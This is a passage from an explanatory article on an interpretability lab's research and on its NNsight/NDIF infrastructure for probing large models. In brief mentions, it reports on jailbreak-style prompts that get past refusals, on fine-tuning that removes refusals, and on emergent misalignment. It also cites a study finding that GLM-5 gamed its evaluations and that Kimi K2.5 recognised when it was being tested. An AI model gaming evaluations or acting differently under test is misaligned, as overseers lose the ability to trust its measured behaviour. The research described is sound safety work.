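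In translation, concept heads supply a word's meaning, while function-vector heads supply the task, here the output language. The team moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese-Chinese prompt about another word, and the model wrote "child" in Chinese. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

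This adds a second component to the 2023 account, in which the function vector triggered the task but it was unclear what carried the word's content. The separation isn't complete, because in both Llama models the same head scored highest as a concept head and as a function-vector head.

*In-Context Algebra*, a later paper by Todd, Jannik Brinkmann, Rohit Gandikota and Bau, extends the study of in-context learning to algebra. Bau lists it among the papers at ICLR 2026.

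### Instructions instead of examples

People more often describe a task to a model than demonstrate it with examples. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues found that function vectors taken from written instructions come from a mostly different set of attention heads than those taken from examples. If so, the function vector described in 2023 is how a model represents a task it has learned from examples, not the task in general.

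Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), a team from Brown, MIT and Northeastern that included Todd and Bau, looked for something the two kinds of prompt have in common. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, presented at ICML, they converted each head's output into words and looked for heads whose words described the task. In Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, one head's top words were forms of "city" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of countries and capitals. For a question about which company makes a product, the same head produced "companies".

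The team called these lexical task heads. A head qualified if one of its ten most probable words matched a prepared list of task terms in at least 10% of prompts, which is a lenient test. On average across 17 tasks, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples, counting only prompts the model answered correctly.

The researchers tested whether the heads matter by averaging the heads' outputs on one kind of prompt, scaling up the averages and inserting them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, naming the country's currency, didn't have the same effect. The heads accounted for as little as 10% of performance on some tasks and as much as 90% on others, so some tasks depend mostly on other parts of the model. The search would also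 miss any head whose output, like the English-French function vector, doesn't decode into sensible words.

These heads help explain why small changes in wording affect a model's answers so much. Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on antonyms varied by a factor of four between prompts. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and more strongly. As the team added examples, accuracy rose with the number or strength of active heads on 14 of the 17 tasks. Strengthening the heads' outputs also corrected the answers to some failed prompts, which is better evidence than the correlation. In this account, a model may represent the right task too weakly to outweigh a competing one. For example, when asked for a product's maker, it may instead name the film in which the product appeared.

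### Training a model that rarely practises copying

All these experiments use fully trained models, so they can't show whether a model must learn to copy before it can learn abstractive tasks. Yin and Steinhardt had found signs that some heads start out as induction heads and later take on other in-context learning roles, but the evidence was correlational. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues intervened during training in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), which EMNLP has accepted for its 2026 conference.

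The team trained two models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on the same text. They trained one normally. For the other, they ignored the error wherever an induction head could have predicted the token. For example, if "public static" had already appeared in a piece of code, they ignored the error on "static" after the next "public". This rule excluded 31.7% of tokens. They called the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

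| Measure | Normal training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever became strong induction heads, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Average accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, when no example shares the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A control model ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, and repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, so the team's choice of which tokens to exclude caused the loss of copying. The HAPAX model still learned the abstractive tasks about as well as the normal model, and at about the same point in training. It also developed function-vector heads, and its performance on the tasks depended on them.

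The last row of the table needs careful reading. In tasks with only a few possible answers, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, the right answer often appears in the examples, so a model can score by copying it. When the right label was missing from the examples, the normal model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. But any label copied from those examples is wrong, which favours a model trained not to copy. The results show that suppressing copying did little harm to abstractive learning overall, but not that it improved it.

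The models were also weak. On antonyms, the task that opened this line of work, the normal model scored 0.7% and the HAPAX model 2.2%. The main comparison used one training run for each model, although a run with 2.8 billion parameters and two more with other random seeds showed similar trends. The HAPAX model also retained some induction-like attention. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that abstractive learning requires many strong induction heads to appear suddenly, but a few weak ones may still be necessary.

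## What else has the lab found inside models, and what is it for?

A function vector represents a task. To answer questions about a text, a model must also keep track of its content, such as which object is where and who knows about it. Three of the lab's papers trace how models do this. Others apply similar methods to problems closer to AI safety, such as a classifier that relies on the wrong cue.

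### Which object is in which box

Fine-tuning can improve abilities that the new training data don't obviously exercise. Two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic solved 82% of a set of puzzles about boxes, compared with 66% for the original. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning had created a new mechanism for the puzzles or improved the existing one.

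Each puzzle places seven objects in labelled boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with a prompt such as "Box F contains the". To find the heads involved, the team used path patching, which overwrites only what one component passes to another. They started with the heads that most directly affect the answer and worked backwards. After they dropped heads that contributed little, 72 remained in four groups:

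1. Structure readers, at the label's earlier mention, collect information about that part of the text.
2. Position detectors, at the label in the final prompt, use this to find the right object's place in the list.
3. Position transmitters carry that place to the last token.
4. Value fetchers use it to attend to the object and copy its name.

The team named the structure readers based only on where they attend, because no intervention revealed what they do. There is better evidence for the function of the two middle groups, the position heads. In a shortened example, one prompt lists a book, a cup and a computer and asks about the third box. Another lists a document, a pot and a cross, in boxes with different labels, and asks about the first. If these heads carry position, moving their outputs from the first prompt to the second should make the model answer "cross", the third object in the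 second list. About 70% of the heads in the two groups carried position by this test.

The team then kept these 72 heads in each model and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
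| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. The old mechanism therefore survived fine-tuning, but it doesn't account for all the improvement. When the team repeated the search in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads in each, roughly the original 72 plus others with the same functions.

To find the step that had improved, Prakash and colleagues moved head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both processed the same text. The value fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models, but those outputs contain the object's name and so partly supply the answer. The position transmitters' outputs also produced a substantial gain, which is better evidence that fine-tuning improved the tracking itself. The researchers studied one task and one base model, and they say more of both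 are needed to show whether fine-tuning usually works this way.

### What a character believes

Tracking beliefs seems harder than tracking boxes because a belief can be false. In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists give to children, Sally doesn't see Anne move an object, and the child must say where Sally will look for it. For *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues wrote simple stories to study how models handle such questions. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains.

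The main experiments used 80 cases that Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model, answered correctly. The team also studied Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They proposed that the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in the story. The hidden state at "coffee" holds the marks for Carla and the cup, along with the mark for the second drink. When the model reads the question, copies of Carla's and the cup's marks reach the final token. Attention matches them to the marks at "coffee" and retrieves the mark for the second drink. Another lookup then uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

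The paper calls each of these steps a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two tokens, which lets it use the later copy to locate the earlier one and retrieve whatever is stored beside it. This is useful when a story comes before the question, because the model can label information without working out every possible answer.

To test the account, the team wrote a second story with new drinks and with the characters and objects in reverse order. The answer to the same question was now "tea", the first drink. They replaced the hidden state at the final token of the original prompt with the one from the second story, one layer at a time. After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the hidden state contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer".

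That answer is wrong for both stories, but the account predicts it. The inserted vector means "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. A vector that carried the answer itself would have produced "tea". A similar test replaced the hidden states at the drink words with those from a version of the story with the sentences reversed, which changed the answer at layers 33 to 38.

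These stories are a weak test of belief because, whenever the answer is a drink, the model only needs to track who poured what. The mechanism resembles the one for boxes, which also passes on a position before fetching a word. The team tested belief more directly by adding sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which should change some answers from "unknown" to a drink. They took hidden states from a story in which one character could see the other and inserted them while the model processed a story in which the character couldn't.

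| Hidden states replaced | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentence only | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer tokens only | After 31 |
| Both | After 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two replacements worked only when combined. A lookback should produce this result if replacing just one copy of a mark stops the two copies from matching. Prakash and colleagues think the information retrieved is the mark of the character being watched, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this. They also caution that the results describe computations and aren't evidence of consciousness.

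### Finding the fruit in a list

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model has a reusable form of a rule such as "is this a fruit?". An attention head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at every token so far (these keys are separate from the ones in ROME). It takes most of its information from tokens whose keys have a large dot product with the query. In Llama-70B, some heads at the end of a prompt attend to exactly the items that satisfy the rule.

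One prompt asked the model to pick a fruit from a list, and another asked for a vehicle from a different list that also contained a fruit. At the end of the second prompt, the team replaced only the queries of 79 selected heads, under 2% of the total, with those from the first prompt. If the queries contain the rule, the model should now pick the fruit from the second list. The team selected the heads using only questions about kinds of objects, then tried the same heads on other rules.

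| Rule moved to a new list | Model ranked the predicted item first |
|---|---|
| Kind of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Landmark's country | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhyme | 4.1% |

The rule also transferred between languages and list formats. The method still worked 80% of the time when no item in the first list fit the rule, so the queries weren't simply carrying an answer. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model pick a fruit or a vehicle 65% of the time. Function-vector heads transferred the object rule in only 0.2% of cases, and concept induction heads in 8.0%, so filter heads seem to do a different job.

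The model also needs these heads for some tasks. When the team stopped them from gathering information from the list, accuracy at picking an item fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when the team did the same to random heads. But accuracy fell only to 89.8% at counting matching items and to 98.6% at checking whether any item matched, so the model must have other ways to do those two tasks.

The transfer almost disappeared when the question came before the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that, in this order, the model checks each item as it reads it and stores a flag on those that match. To test this, they replaced one item's hidden states with those from a prompt in which it was the right answer, and every other item's with those from prompts in which that item was wrong. They also replaced the hidden states at the end of the prompt with those from a run with another question. When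 they made this second replacement in the early-to-middle layers, the model chose the flagged item, even though it answered neither question. The same procedure had little effect when the question came after the list.

Programmers call these strategies lazy and eager evaluation. The team concludes that such patterns arise from the demands of a task rather than from a model's architecture. The experiments can't establish this, because both models the team tested, Llama-70B and Gemma-27B, are transformers.

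### Removing the wrong cue from a classifier

Sen Sharma and colleagues warn that findings about mechanisms don't make models safer without further work. Marks, Rager and colleagues attempted some of that work in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024; ICLR 2025). They wanted to find and remove an unintended cue without examples that show the cue to be wrong.

Because single neurons often have several unrelated functions, the team worked with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as

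hidden state = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is its strength in this hidden state. Most of the strengths are zero. The team trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters, and left the error term in the calculation because it still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. They then estimated how much each feature affects an output:

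effect of a feature ≈ gradient of the output × (new strength − old strength)

One such calculation covers many features at once, and the team made it more accurate by using gradients at ten points between the old and new strengths. On sentences where the verb must agree with the subject, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

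For the main test, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender. The team found 67 features it relied on, looked at texts that activated each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. They set those to zero, a method they call SHIFT. The table shows results on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

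| Classifier | Right profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This result almost matches that of a classifier trained on data without the problem. Removing neurons didn't work as well, even when the team used the balanced data to choose them, and people could interpret almost none of the neurons. On the lab's later MIB benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons for locating a known concept. That is compatible with the SHIFT result, because SHIFT relies on features that a person can understand without knowing the cue in advance.

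That dependence also limits the method, because people easily recognise features for female-associated language but might miss a cue they don't understand. SHIFT also needs autoencoders for the model being studied, and anything in their error terms stays unexplained.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. Earlier research had found a direction in their hidden states that controls refusal, and researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025), a NeurIPS paper that Bau co-wrote, tested this assumption in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. It compared hidden states at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that precede the model's reply.

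When the model accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones, its hidden states at the end of the request still mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The team calculated a harmfulness direction at the first position by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They calculated a refusal direction at the second position in a similar way.

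Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can cause a refusal, so refusals alone can't show whether the two differ. The team instead asked the models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is strong evidence that the two directions do different things, at least in these models.

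Zhao and colleagues used the difference to build a detector, Latent Guard, which scores a request by whether its hidden states are closer to the average for harmful examples or for harmless ones. They used cases that the chat models had handled wrongly to compare it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify requests.

| Chat model | Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3 | Harmless but refused: Latent Guard | Harmful but accepted: Llama Guard 3 | Harmful but accepted: Latent Guard |
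|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 84.4% | 100.0% | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 50.0% | 78.5% | 37.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 50.0% | 91.6% | 59.4% | 54.6% |

Results were more mixed on prompts written to get past refusals. Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 on persuasive rewordings in all three models, but it still missed from a quarter to more than half of them, depending on the model. On another type of prompt in Qwen2, it caught 53.5%, while Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. Its score for harmful requests barely changed after the team fine-tuned a model to accept them, which is useful because such training can remove refusals. The score measures only which group of examples a hidden state resembles, though the paper calls it the model's "belief" about harm.

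The lab continued its safety-related work in two papers from 2026. One, a preprint, is about emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The other, *Identifying Introspection from the Inside* (COLM 2026), is about models' access to their own internal states.

### Useful problems or open questions?

Researchers disagree about how much of this work the field should do. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the tests of activation patching and leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced in late 2025 that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) urged researchers in industry and universities who share his team's goals to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and to measure their progress on proxy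 tasks, measurable stand-ins for those problems.

One reason is that complete understanding may be out of reach. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Another is that simple methods often work. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) cites Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being tested, where adding a vector to hidden states worked better than more complex methods. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes". If a simple tool solves the problem, researchers need a reason to do the extra work of explaining the mechanism in detail.

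The lab's own history supports the demand for a concrete test. Hase and colleagues exposed a limit of causal tracing by testing it on a practical task, choosing which layer to edit. That limit had not been visible from the tracing maps alone.

Bau replied at a NeurIPS workshop and then in a blog post, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He compares the field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when artisans on Murano ground fine glass into spectacles. He acknowledges the value of this practical work, saying he would be nearly blind without glasses. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker combined lenses into a spyglass. Galileo built his own the next year, increased its magnification from threefold to twentyfold, and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found moons around Jupiter. They gave him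 direct evidence for Copernicus's claim that the Earth is a planet like the others.

Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. Until now, people have had only their own minds as an example of rational thought. Now they have another, which they can take apart and inspect at every step. This could turn old philosophical questions about thinking, belief and meaning into scientific ones. No one can write a proxy task for a discovery they can't yet imagine. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a similar point, that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

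The Galileo analogy doesn't show how often curiosity leads to discoveries, because people remember Galileo for having found something. A reader of Bau's post also objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he was already working on the great questions of his time. Bau agreed, added context to the post, and wrote that some questions are more important than others. Researchers therefore need a way to choose between questions, which is much of what Nanda is trying to provide.

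Their positions are closer than the titles suggest. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that curiosity-driven work can be very effective, but recommends a time limit and a proxy task at the end because researchers can get lost in it. Bau runs practical projects too. He divides the lab's aims into detecting when a model's output differs from its internal knowledge, helping people understand and learn from AI, and basic science. He considers the second aim the most important and says the field does too little of it. So part of the disagreement is about goals, which better experiments won't resolve.

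They also differ over whether a result needs a practical test. The lookback experiments suggest that it doesn't always, because the team used its account to predict a specific and unlikely answer, "beer", and the prediction could easily have been wrong. But this shows only that the account is right for those stories. Testing whether it helps anyone detect deception in a deployed model requires the kind of task Nanda recommends.

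The lab's clearest practical success is in image generation. Concept Sliders are small adjustments to a diffusion model's weights that let an artist vary one attribute of a picture, such as a person's age. Bau says they have been popular with artists. SHIFT and Latent Guard also address practical problems, but their published tests cover only models with up to 8 billion parameters. The team has used filter heads to classify objects without training a probe, in a test on 238 objects. The work on entity tracking and lookbacks has so far produced explanations but no tools.

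## How can researchers experiment on a model too large for them to run?

Many of the lab's experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and memory is one reason. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

A high-end graphics processing unit (GPU), such as Nvidia's H100, has about 80 GB of memory, so a researcher needs at least eleven of them just to load the model. Hidden states and gradients take up additional memory. By the same calculation, GPT-2 XL needs only 3 GB.

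Besides hardware, researchers need code that can work with a model split across several machines. Each GPU holds a slice of the model, and the code has to find the right slice before it can read or change a hidden state. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) note in *NNsight and NDIF* that well-equipped labs can manage models of up to 70 billion parameters, but that larger models are much more complex to work with. Companies solve these problems for paying customers, but their services return only a model's output. Most open-source programs for sharing a model among many users also hide its internals.

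Researchers can run their experiments on NDIF, the lab's public service, which keeps large models loaded. They write the experiments with NNsight, the lab's open-source extension of PyTorch, the widely used Python library for neural networks. NNsight lets them read and change a model's internal values.

### What researchers were studying in 2024

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined how far research lagged behind the available models, starting with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability. They excluded surveys, tutorials, work from before 2019, and papers that tested only closed models, custom models or architectures other than transformers, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

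Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40%, although models with much higher scores were available to download. In 2019-20, the median open-weight model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model that researchers studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The survey covers only papers cited in one review, and the team had to estimate MMLU scores from model size for a few models, mainly older ones. It also can't show why researchers chose small models. Cost is one possible reason, but small models are also quicker to analyse thoroughly and allow comparisons with earlier results. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues claim only that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the explanation.

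These figures describe the field in 2024. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract from Northeastern, still relies on the same 184 papers. A new count would need a different measure because small models have improved. Llama-3.1 8B scores well above 40% on MMLU, so researchers who had moved from GPT-J to that model would seem to have caught up without studying anything much larger.

Some questions require very large models. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), which presents a rival tool, cites a study in which Read and colleagues found signs that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, was gaming its evaluations. They also found that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, could recognise when it was being evaluated. Researchers couldn't have studied this behaviour in smaller models, which didn't show it.

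### Turning an experiment into a graph

An intervention experiment combines code that runs the model with code that reads or changes the model's internal values during the run. In PyTorch, researchers usually combine them with hooks, which are functions that the program calls whenever a chosen part of the model runs. Hooks work well when the model and the experiment are on the same machine. NNsight separates the experiment's code from the code that runs the model, so researchers can send the experiment to the machine that has the model.

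The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a tracing context, a marked block of Python that doesn't run immediately. In the 2024 design, NNsight supplies a placeholder for each internal value and records every operation the code performs on it. The researcher's computer needs only an outline of the model that gives the shapes of its weights but not their values. This outline is enough to catch many mistakes, such as adding vectors of different lengths, before the experiment runs on the large model.

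The resulting record is called an intervention graph. The model's own computation is also a graph, made up of values V and operations A, such as its layers. The experiment adds its own values V′ and operations A′, and two kinds of connection join the graphs:

getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter passes a value from the model to an operation in the experiment, and a setter passes a value from the experiment to an operation in the model. Recording a hidden state requires a getter, and overwriting one requires a setter. Activation patching uses both. The getter takes a hidden state from one prompt, and the setter inserts it into another.

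The combined graph can't contain a loop. For example, an edit to layer 5 can't depend on the output of layer 20 in the same run, because the model has to finish layer 5 before it can compute layer 20. The researcher would have to record layer 20's output in one run and use it in the next.

The 2024 paper demonstrates this with three neurons in Llama-3.1 8B. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the intervention is at the last matrix of the MLP in layer 16, the counterpart of the matrix that ROME edits in GPT models. The vector that enters this matrix contains one number for each neuron, and the experiment sets three of those numbers to 10 at the last token. With some names changed, the code is:

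```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    matrix.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

The experiment begins when Python reaches the end of the block. The model runs normally up to layer 16, where a getter passes the vector to the experiment. The experiment overwrites the three numbers, and a setter returns the vector to the matrix. The later layers then use the changed values, and another getter collects the final output. The `save` command marks that output to be sent back. The intervention changes the model's answer from "truth" to "lie".

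The same intervention takes six lines with PyTorch hooks, so NNsight saves a little typing. The `remote=True` argument matters more, because it sends the experiment to NDIF instead of running the model on the researcher's own machine. A researcher can therefore develop a method on a small model and run much the same code on a large one, although the relevant layers and neurons will differ. The example shows how the software works, but one prompt is little evidence of what the three neurons normally do.

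NNsight supports all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on arrays of numbers, and it works with any PyTorch network, not only transformers. Researchers can use it to change hidden states, calculate gradients, and train a probe or a small set of added weights on the remote model.

### Sharing one copy of the model

NNsight converts the graph to a text format and sends it to NDIF along with the prompt. NDIF spreads a model such as Llama 3.1 405B over many GPUs, and each group of GPUs that holds a part of the model receives the whole graph. When an experiment uses a hidden state, the system gathers the pieces into a complete vector, carries out the operation and splits the result up again. The researcher doesn't have to write code for this. NDIF then returns only the values the researcher saved.

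Many people can use the same copy of a model because an intervention affects only the request that contains it. If one user zeroes a layer, the next user still gets the original model. NDIF uses Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish their weights, to check that users have the developer's permission to use a model.

Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic, also lets the company's researchers inspect and change large models remotely. It runs any code they write, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider unsafe on a shared model, so each user needs a separate copy. Separate copies of an 810 GB model soon become very expensive.

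In the 2024 version of NDIF, users shared a model by taking turns. The team simulated between 1 and 100 people sending requests to Llama-3.1 8B at once. The median response time increased roughly in line with the number of users, and individual times became less predictable. The team planned to let several users' requests run together in one batch.

### When the remote service is faster

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a conventional computing cluster, where a researcher reserves a machine and loads the model onto it. They timed activation patching on one batch of 32 sentences like the John and Mary example. The table gives some of the times in seconds. OPT is a family of open-weight models from Meta.

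| Model | Cluster: loading | Cluster: patching | NDIF: setup | NDIF: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

NDIF's whole advantage comes from having the model already loaded. The patching itself took longer on NDIF for every model, partly because the request and the results have to travel over a network. For a single batch on the largest OPT model, NDIF saves about 22 seconds overall. But a cluster user loads the model only once, while the extra 0.85 seconds on NDIF recurs with every batch. For *n* batches, the two take equally long when

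23.70 + 1.89*n* = 0.42 + 2.74*n*

so the cluster becomes faster after about 27 batches. For Llama-3.1 70B, it takes a little over 110.

For example, the largest OPT model has 64 layers, so causal tracing on one eight-token sentence means restoring 512 hidden states, in 16 batches of 32. If every batch took as long as in the test, NDIF would finish in about 44 seconds and the cluster in about 54. But for 1,000 such sentences, NDIF would need 12.2 hours and the cluster 8.4.

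This estimate excludes time spent waiting for other users' requests on NDIF or for a free machine on the cluster. NNsight can reduce communication delays by combining many runs into one request, called a session. The comparison matters only to researchers with a suitable cluster, since an extra second per batch is a minor drawback for those without one.

The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. To change a hidden state in Petals, a user has to download it, change it locally and send it back. The team installed both systems on a server with a single GPU, connected to the user by a network that carried about 60 MB per second. The two systems took about the same time to run a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching.

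The difference comes from the amount of data sent. Suppose each hidden state contains 8,192 two-byte numbers, and a researcher wants to change one layer for 32 prompts of 20 tokens each. The hidden states come to about 10 MB, which would take about 0.17 seconds to send in each direction. With NDIF, the server can make the change and calculate the logit difference for each prompt, so it has to return only 32 numbers.

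### Who pays for NDIF and who can use it

In 2024, the US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern for NDIF. Bau leads the project with Wallace, Guha, Bell and Brodley. Northeastern develops the software, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign provides the computing power. NDIF also lists three software engineers and an outreach manager, which is a small staff for a national service. NDIF works with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges to reach researchers in other fields.

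In Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence*, Bau compared NDIF to an MRI scanner for AI, except that "We can read every single neuron at every single moment." Guha said researchers needed it because they couldn't rent existing commercial services for experiments on internals, which require running a network very differently from how a company runs it for customers.

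The team first tested the service with a pilot group on Llama 3.1 405B. By April 2026, it was open and free to use. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the computing resources are for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, who create an account through CILogin. Others can still use NNsight on their own hardware. The server software is open source, so another institution could run a similar service. A web application called Workbench lets people run some experiments without writing code.

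In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* displayed four models:

- Llama-3.1-405B.
- gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.
- GPT-J, which the lab used in many of its earlier experiments.
- FLUX.1-Schnell, an image generator with 12 billion parameters.

Users can also ask NDIF to load other models, including checkpoints, the versions that developers save during training. Checkpoints let researchers study how a mechanism develops, as the lab did when it gave models little training in copying.

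When Llama-3.1-405B came out in 2024, it was much larger than the models most researchers were studying. Developers have since released open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters, so the gap that the survey measured will return unless NDIF keeps adding new models. Adding a model requires memory and often changes to the software.

It is harder to tell how much people use the service. NDIF claims to have reached more than 100 universities and labs and to have more than 1,000 research citations, but a citation might refer to someone who used NNsight only on a local machine. The 2026 conference abstract credits NDIF with supporting research on how language models represent concepts across languages, reason about other people's beliefs and process sentences. In 2026, NNsight had 951 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the NDIF server had 45, according to Good First Issue's *ndif-team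 repositories*. Stars measure interest in the code, and few people need to run the server themselves, so its star count is a poor guide to how many people send it experiments.

The project still had federal support in 2026. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists NDIF among the projects that use the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers access to computing, data and models. NDIF also still uses the DeltaAI cluster at NCSA. But access to computing doesn't guarantee money for the engineers who maintain the software, so the service's long-term future also depends on what funding follows the original grant.

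### How NNsight has changed

NNsight no longer works exactly as the 2024 paper describes. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, version 0.6.2 captures the researcher's code and runs it alongside the model in a separate thread. When the code requests a layer's output, it waits until the model has computed that layer, then receives the actual numbers instead of a placeholder. The code therefore has to request layers in the order the model runs them. If it requests layer 5 and then layer 2, it fails because the model has already run layer 2.

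This makes the code behave more like ordinary Python. By its own description, version 0.8.4 of NDIF's *nnsight*, from November 2026, uses the same basic approach. But it may make it harder for many users to share a model, because the 2024 argument for sharing was that a graph of recorded operations is safer than arbitrary code. If the service now runs users' own code, it needs some other protection, such as isolating each request from the rest.

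Other changes were meant to make experiments faster. In December 2025, the team rebuilt NNsight's support for vLLM, a popular program for running large models efficiently, so that interventions could run on a model split across several GPUs. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) also describes faster handling of experiments with many interventions, as well as a display that shows whether a remote job is waiting, running or complete.

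### Tools for researchers with their own hardware

Several other tools do what NNsight does on a local machine. TransformerLens is designed for GPT-style language models. Pyvene lets researchers describe an intervention through settings instead of writing each step, and it can also run on top of NNsight. Penzai offers similar functions for JAX, an alternative to PyTorch. Bau wrote an earlier library, baukit, which cannot send experiments to a remote model.

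Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NNsight, TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit ran at about the same speed locally. Each took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds to patch a batch in Llama-3.1 8B. TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 4.5 to 6 seconds for the others, probably because it converts the weights to a standard format. The team suggests choosing among the four based on their features.

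Researchers who use these libraries still have to find the hardware. They can rent GPUs, which gives them full control of the weights and no queue, but they have to set up the model themselves and pay for the machines even when they are idle. The timings above suggest that NDIF is better suited to short, exploratory experiments, while renting is better for long automated runs, if the researcher can afford it.

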